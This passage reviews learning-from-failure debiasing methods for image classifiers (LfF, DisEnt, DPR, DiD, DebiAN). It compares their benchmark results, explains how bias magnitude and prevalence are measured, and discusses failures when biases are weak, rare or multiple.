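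Ordinary validation data do not solve the problem of choosing a model on these benchmarks. According to *Diffusing DeBias*, all 1,000 validation images in BFFHQ are aligned, so a classifier that used only gender would get a perfect score. BAR has no validation set. For CelebA, Nam and colleagues used the official validation images as their test set, so those images could not serve as separate validation data.

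One of Nam and colleagues' reviewers raised a related concern. If researchers choose settings based on scores on benchmarks whose biases they know, their knowledge of those biases influences the method even if training uses no bias labels. Nam and colleagues replied that they took every setting except q from training a standard network, without considering the bias. Users could do the same, which is an advantage of LfF. But the training length that suits a standard network may not suit LfF, because LfF's accuracy can fall late in training.

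JTT can do poorly when labelled validation images are missing. Its developers tuned it on such images, but the PGD researchers tuned it on part of the biased training data. JTT then scored 77.93% on BFFHQ, hardly better than standard training and four points below LfF. It still did well on the digits, with 95.07% at 1% conflicting images. On CelebA, JTT's published worst-group accuracy is 81.5%, higher than LfF's 77.2%. A ranking of the two methods therefore means little unless it comes with details of how they were tuned.

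Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. *Diffusing DeBias* does not use a validation set to decide when to stop training, but it trained its biased classifier for 100 passes with a weight decay of 1.0 on BFFHQ, and for 50 passes with a weight decay of 0.01 on the other datasets. Someone with a new dataset would have to guess which of these settings to use.

### Comparison with later methods

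Han and colleagues compared DPR with other methods, taking most of the earlier scores from the PGD paper and following its settings for Colored MNIST and BFFHQ. The table combines results from both papers. In Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, 0.5% of the training images conflict with the bias.

| Method | Colored MNIST, unbiased | BFFHQ, unbiased | BFFHQ, conflicting | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
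| Standard training | 60.94% | 77.77% | 55.93% | 47.7% |
| LfF | 91.35% | 82.13% | – | 77.2% |
| DisEnt | 94.56% | 82.77% | 66.00% | – |
| PGD | 96.88% | 84.20% | 70.07% | 88.8% |
| DPR | 97.52% | 87.57% | 76.80% | 88.9% |

LfF and DisEnt are now well behind DPR on faces. DisEnt is about 11 points lower on the conflicting images in BFFHQ, and LfF is about 12 points lower on CelebA's worst group. On the digits, the differences almost disappear as conflicting images become more common. With 5% conflicting images, LfF scored 98.18%, DisEnt 98.35% and DPR 98.62%. On BAR, DPR reached 66.11%, but its standard deviation of 3.29 points is larger than its lead over LfF or DisEnt.

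Data augmentation accounts for much of DPR's lead on BFFHQ. Random rotation, colour jitter and changes of crop raised DPR's conflicting accuracy from 63.40%, about the same as DisEnt's original score, to 76.80%. Augmentation helped only when f_D started from the weights of the biased network. Without that initialisation, DPR scored 55.60% even with augmentation.

The Group DRO version of the method in *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reached 74.67% accuracy on the conflicting faces, slightly above the 73.60% the paper lists for ETF-Debias, another method that needs no bias labels. This version shows the same trade-off, since its overall accuracy of 81.27% implies that it classified about 88% of the aligned faces correctly, compared with about 98% for DPR. The version that replaces f_B in LfF was less accurate on the conflicting faces (70.93%) but more accurate on the aligned ones (about 95%).

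## Data where the bias is weak, rare, absent or one of several

In the usual benchmarks, nearly every value of the bias attribute points strongly to one class, and researchers study only one bias at a time. Kuang and colleagues argue that real biases are usually weaker and affect fewer examples. When they tested LfF and DisEnt on data with weaker or rarer biases, both methods did worse than standard training.

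### Bias magnitude and prevalence

Kuang and colleagues measure bias separately for each value of the bias attribute, such as red or green. The bias magnitude of a value a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the labels in the whole dataset and the labels of the examples with that value:

magnitude(a) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / P(y | a)].

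Suppose two kinds of bird are equally common, and 95% of the images with a water background show waterbirds. The magnitude of "water" is then

0.5 log(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83.

If only 60% of those images showed waterbirds, the magnitude would be about 0.02.

Bias prevalence is the share of examples whose bias value has a magnitude above a threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(a), over all values a with magnitude(a) > θ.

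All other examples are bias-neutral. With two equally common classes and a threshold of 0.1, a value counts as biased if more than about 71% of the examples with that value belong to one class.

Nam and colleagues define bias using the conditional entropy H(y | a_b), which averages over all values of the bias attribute. A rare value that predicts the label almost perfectly has a high magnitude but hardly changes this average.

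Kuang and colleagues looked at the correlation between skateboards and men in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and between race and risk level in COMPAS, a table of scores from a commercial algorithm that estimates a convicted person's risk of reoffending. At a threshold of 0.1, they found a prevalence of 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS. In the usual benchmarks, prevalence is 1.

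They also prove, for two classes and two bias values, that both values can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as the class it is associated with. Even then, the more common value becomes almost neutral if the classes differ greatly in size. Suppose 5% of the examples belong to a class and 5% show an object associated with that class. If 90.5% of the examples with the object belong to the class, then 99.5% of those without it belong to the other class. The object has a magnitude of 2.04, but its absence has a magnitude of only 0.07, because almost all examples belong to the other class. Prevalence at the 0.1 threshold is therefore 5%.

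### How typical these datasets are

Two measurements, each of only one pair of attributes, are little evidence about real data in general. A COCO photograph without a skateboard may contain another object that predicts gender, so the prevalence for all objects together could be much higher than 0.08. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) cites earlier research that found that over 90% of the object correlations in COCO lean towards men.

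Evidence from other real datasets is mixed. Kuang and colleagues plotted two more tabular datasets, one of incomes and one of credit ratings, and neither looked like the benchmarks. CelebA did look like them, with heavy makeup as the target and gender as the bias attribute.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, report that blond men make up 0.86% of CelebA's training photographs, that non-blond men are about 50 times as common, and that non-blond people outnumber blond people 5.7 to 1. From these numbers, when hair colour is the target, the magnitude is about 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women. At a threshold of 0.1, the photographs of women, which are more than half of the dataset, would be neutral.

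Having many neutral examples does not always make LfF fail. In Nam and colleagues' experiment on this task, LfF greatly improved accuracy on bias-conflicting examples. In Shrestha and colleagues' comparison, its unbiased accuracy was 77.8%, slightly below the 80.3% of standard training.

### Why neutral examples cause trouble

Suppose that red backgrounds almost always go with the digit 6 and that the other colours predict nothing. LfF can then fail in four steps:

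1. f_B learns from the red images that red means 6. On the other images colour does not help, so it learns the shapes of the digits.
2. Its loss becomes small on most of the neutral images.
3. These images therefore get a low relative difficulty score W.
4. f_D learns little from them, although they are the best examples of the target without the bias.

GCE does not prevent this, because it does not restrict f_B to images that show the bias.

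If the data have no bias, f_B is an ordinary digit classifier. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 95% of the images and 0.01 on the other 5%, while f_D gives it 0.5 on all of them. The weights are 0.014 and 0.87, so the 5% that f_B misclassifies have about 77% of the total weight. f_D would learn mainly from unusual or badly written digits.

Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights that LfF and DisEnt gave to images of coloured digits with one biased colour, and found that both methods gave neutral images little weight.

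### Results with weaker and rarer biases

To test the methods, Kuang and colleagues made several versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 and of Colored MNIST with coloured backgrounds. In the severe version, each of the ten bias values matches its class 98% of the time. In the weak version, each matches 50% of the time. In the rare version, only one value matches a class, and it does so 98% of the time. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set.

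| Dataset | Bias | Standard training | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Severe | 53.38% | 64.59% | 67.45% |
| Colored MNIST | Weak | 91.73% | 69.74% | 74.93% |
| Colored MNIST | Rare | 89.82% | 63.35% | 72.18% |
| Colored MNIST | None | 94.14% | 70.19% | 75.24% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Severe | 35.43% | 39.04% | 39.51% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Weak | 64.29% | 55.44% | 56.06% |
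| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Rare | 65.05% | 54.15% | 54.53% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | None | 67.91% | 52.04% | 58.50% |

Both methods raised accuracy when the bias was severe and lowered it in every other case, by 17 to 26 points on the digits and 8 to 16 points on the photographs. They also lowered accuracy on the conflicting images, where they are supposed to raise it. On the digits with a rare bias, accuracy on the conflicting images was 85.25% with standard training, 66.52% with DisEnt and 57.98% with LfF.

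Kuang and colleagues describe the weak version as low in both magnitude and prevalence, but their formula gives each of the ten colours a magnitude of about 0.37. That is above the 0.1 threshold, so prevalence is 1. They count none of its images as neutral, so neutral images cannot explain the failure there. A likelier reason is that colour is wrong for half of the images, which gives f_B plenty of examples to learn the digits from. LfF scored almost the same with a weak bias as with none, which fits this explanation.

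Similarly, the other colours in the rare version are not completely neutral. If all ten colours are equally common, 98% of the images of the chosen digit have the chosen colour, so any other colour nearly rules that digit out.

BiasEnsemble removes suspected conflicting images from f_B's training data. On unbiased digits, this reduced the harm from LfF, raising its accuracy from 70.19% to 84.14%. On unbiased photographs, it added less than four points, and LfF remained 12 points behind standard training.

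When 5% of the training images conflicted with the bias, the methods' effect varied by dataset, so these results do not show exactly how weak a bias must be before the methods do worse than standard training. On coloured digits, Do and colleagues found almost no difference between standard training (97.04%), LfF (97.40%) and DisEnt (96.74%). On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF scored almost 11 points higher than standard training. On BFFHQ, both methods did worse than standard training.

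Kuang and colleagues also report a failure on Waterbirds, although its bias is severe. LfF scored 50.02%, DisEnt 56.75% and standard training 56.53%. They describe these as worst-group accuracies, but LfF's score did not vary between three runs, which suggests that the network gave every image the same label. That would give an average of 50% over the four groups, but 0% in the worst group. The networks also started from random weights, which makes it hard to learn from such a small dataset. The much higher LfF score listed in *Diffusing DeBias* is probably a better guide to what the method can do.

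NICO is a set of animal photographs in which each animal appears in seven contexts, some much more common than others. The test set adds three new contexts. LfF scored 51.69%, nine points above standard training (42.61%), while DisEnt scored three points below standard training. LfF could still use the bias in NICO, although it is less uniform than in the coloured digits.

### Hiding the target from f_B

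Kuang and colleagues' remedy, Debias in Destruction (DiD), makes it harder for f_B to learn the target. It cuts each of f_B's training images into square patches and shuffles the patches, which destroys most shapes but preserves colour and many kinds of image damage. f_D still trains on the original images, with the usual weights.

On unbiased digits, an f_B that cannot recognise shapes has no feature it can use to predict the label. It gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about 2.30 on every image. If f_D gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on every image, W is 0.77 for all of them, so LfF behaves like standard training.

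The next table gives average accuracy on the same test sets as before.

| Dataset | Bias | Standard training | LfF with DiD | DisEnt with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Severe | 53.38% | 68.00% | 70.51% |
| Colored MNIST | Weak | 91.73% | 91.15% | 91.38% |
| Colored MNIST | Rare | 89.82% | 89.12% | 88.99% |
| Colored MNIST | None | 94.14% | 93.18% | 92.24% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Severe | 35.43% | 41.55% | 42.80% |
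| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Weak | 64.29% | 62.78% | 61.98% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Rare | 65.05% | 63.06% | 61.61% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | None | 67.91% | 57.29% | 64.58% |

DiD removed nearly all the harm on the digits and much of it on the photographs. But without a severe bias, average accuracy was still slightly or clearly below standard training in every case. The main exception was conflicting accuracy on the digits with a rare bias, which rose to 90.54% for LfF with DiD, five points above standard training.

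The gains on photographs are smaller because texture and colour also help to identify objects, and shuffling does not remove them. The gains also depend heavily on patch size. On photographs with a rare bias, LfF reached 63.06% with patches 8 pixels wide. With patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels it scored between 53.69% and 55.40%, about the same as without shuffling. Shuffling single pixels or covering the centre of the image was not much better. A user would need test images with balanced biases to find the right size, and LfF was meant to avoid that need.

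DiD also requires knowledge of the target. Kuang and colleagues argue that users usually know what they want a classifier to recognise, so this is a weaker requirement than knowing the bias. They shuffled patches of f_B's images when the target was an object's shape, but converted the images to greyscale when the target was hair colour in CelebA.

The user must also know that the change leaves the bias visible. Shuffling works if the bias is colour or noise. In BFFHQ, it would probably damage the signs of both age and gender, since they depend on the arrangement of the face. DiD with shuffled patches therefore makes nearly the same assumption as ReBias, whose second network can respond only to small patches.

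### Several biases at once

Nam and colleagues argued that LfF handles several biases by default because it does not need a description of any of them. They cited its results on CelebA, where many attributes may correlate with the label. But they measured only the bias towards gender, so the results do not show whether f_D relied on something else.

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* tested the claim on Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left and right sides of the background have different colours. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. LfF's f_B identified the images that conflicted with the left colour perfectly, but did no better than chance for the right colour.

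Giving more weight to the images with an unusual left colour does not remove the other bias, because 95% of them still have the usual right colour. If these images had half of the total weight, the left colour would match the label for only half of the weight, but the right colour would still match it for 95%, so f_D could use the right colour as a shortcut. The table compares LfF with standard training and with DebiAN, the method proposed in the same paper.

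| Left colour | Right colour | Standard training | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| Average of the four | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 72.0% |

LfF went from relying on the left colour to relying almost completely on the right one. For all three methods, the average is also higher than accuracy would be on digits with random colours. About 81% of those images would conflict with both colours, and accuracy would be roughly 16% for standard training, 14% for LfF and 29% for DebiAN.

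DebiAN looks for biases in the classifier instead of in the data. One network divides the images of each class into two groups so that the classifier's confidence differs as much as possible between them. The classifier then gives more weight to the group it does worse on, and the two steps alternate. If the classifier switches to a second bias, the first network can find it too. Even so, DebiAN's accuracy on the images that conflict with both colours is poor, at 16%.

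In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in more realistic images. Their dataset, UrbanCars, shows city and country cars on city or country backgrounds, each with another object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. LfF raised accuracy on cars with an unusual background from 82.3% to 85.6%, but lowered it on cars with an unusual object from 86.4% to 78.8%.

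Li and colleagues explain this by the order in which a network learns the two cues. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object on 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. A method that identifies the bias from early training therefore mainly finds the background.

On UrbanCars, LfF raised accuracy from 28.4% to 34.0% when both the background and the object were unusual. The unweighted average over the four combinations of usual or unusual background and object was about 74% with or without LfF. However, Li and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires labels for both biases.

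*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified model to explain why correcting one bias can help some groups and harm others. Each cue in the model has a strength of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is how often the cue agrees with the label. A linear classifier adds the strengths of the cues that support the correct label and subtracts the strengths of those that oppose it. The classifier is right if the result, called the margin, is positive.

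Two biases with ρ = 0.95 each have a strength of 2.94. Suppose the target has a strength of 2, and training removes the classifier's reliance on the background.

| Image | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual object | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Unusual background, usual object | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Usual background, unusual object | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| Unusual background, unusual object | −3.9 | −0.9 |

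Before the correction, a usual background cancels the effect of an unusual object. After the correction it no longer does, and the classifier gets the third kind of image wrong. The classifier does better on images where both biases are misleading, but still gets them wrong. These changes go in the same directions as in UrbanCars.

Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as training removes more biases. The theory covers training on edited images, such as photographs with new backgrounds, not reweighting, so it applies to LfF only by analogy. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples in a simulation, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. A partial correction such as LfF's may therefore do less harm than the model predicts.

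Shrestha and colleagues report results more favourable to LfF. In their dataset, Biased MNIST, a digit appears in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven attributes, including the digit's colour, its position, the background texture and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit 70% of the time. LfF reached 56.6% unbiased accuracy, compared with 42.0% for standard training. Five methods that used bias labels all did worse than standard training, including Group DRO at 27.2%.

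Several differences from the Multi-Color MNIST test may explain why LfF did so well here. If the attributes vary independently within each class, only about 8% of the training images fit all seven biases, so no single shortcut works nearly as well as in Multi-Color MNIST. Shrestha and colleagues also tuned every method on unbiased validation data, while the Multi-Color MNIST test used LfF's settings for ordinary Colored MNIST.

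On CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues found that LfF had better unbiased accuracy with q = 0.1 than with the usual 0.7. With q = 0.7, it classified 86% of the rarest group correctly but did badly on the others. Kuang and colleagues used the default settings, so tuning might also have reduced the harm they found on weakly biased data.

More recent work still treats data with several biases as an open problem. *MiMu* (2025), a study of multiple shortcuts in transformers, suggests that adding a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves the interaction for further study. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to use an unknown one, which tests for the known shortcut will not reveal. Results on BFFHQ that measure only gender bias have the same limitation.

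When bias labels are missing, *Bias In, Bias Out?* gives each image only one substitute label, which cannot record separately whether the background is unusual and whether a nearby object is unusual.

### Other kinds of data

Biases in speech can differ greatly from those in the image benchmarks. In *EMO-Debias*, which adapts LfF and DisEnt to recognising emotions, one training set has 20 times as many men as women for four emotions and the reverse for the other four. Even so, gender alone is a weak predictor of emotion. Always guessing "neutral" would be right for 49.8% of the training recordings, and guessing "neutral" for men and "sad" for women would raise this to only 54.5%.

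The labels for these recordings also affect the score W. Several listeners judged each recording, and the networks learn to predict how the votes were divided. If the votes split 60 to 40 between two emotions, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.67. Early in training, when f_D spreads its probability evenly over eight emotions, W for this recording is at least 0.24. At that stage, if the votes for a recording are unanimous and f_B gives the chosen emotion a probability of 0.99, W is 0.005. Ambiguous recordings can therefore get much more weight for reasons unrelated to gender.

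Kuang and colleagues tested JTT on text. In one task, the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the bias came from words such as "not". JTT lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.41% under standard training to 73.02%. Shuffling the words for the first network, the textual version of DiD, raised it only to 75.73%. On online comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims correlate with toxicity, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 50.87% to 59.49%, and shuffling raised it to 65.90%. These results suggest that the problem is not limited to images, but they do not measure how LfF or DisEnt performs on text.

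Shrestha and colleagues tested LfF on answering questions about photographs, a task with many biases in both the wording and the images. LfF scored 45.1%, compared with 44.8% for standard training. They ran each method only once on this task, so the difference means little.

Medical images can also contain several shortcuts. Li and colleagues cite research in which models for diagnosing COVID-19 became much less accurate when cues such as hospital tags were removed. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, which includes LfF and DisEnt in its comparison of methods on medical images, does not cover weak biases.

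The DebiAN paper includes a test in which nobody chose the bias in advance. The networks learned to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and classrooms, from one collection of photographs and then classified photographs from another. Standard training reached 79.3%, LfF 71.1% and DebiAN 80.0%. DebiAN's first network separated bedrooms by bed size and restaurants by whether they were indoors or outdoors. The standard classifier did worse on bedrooms with twin beds and on outdoor restaurants.
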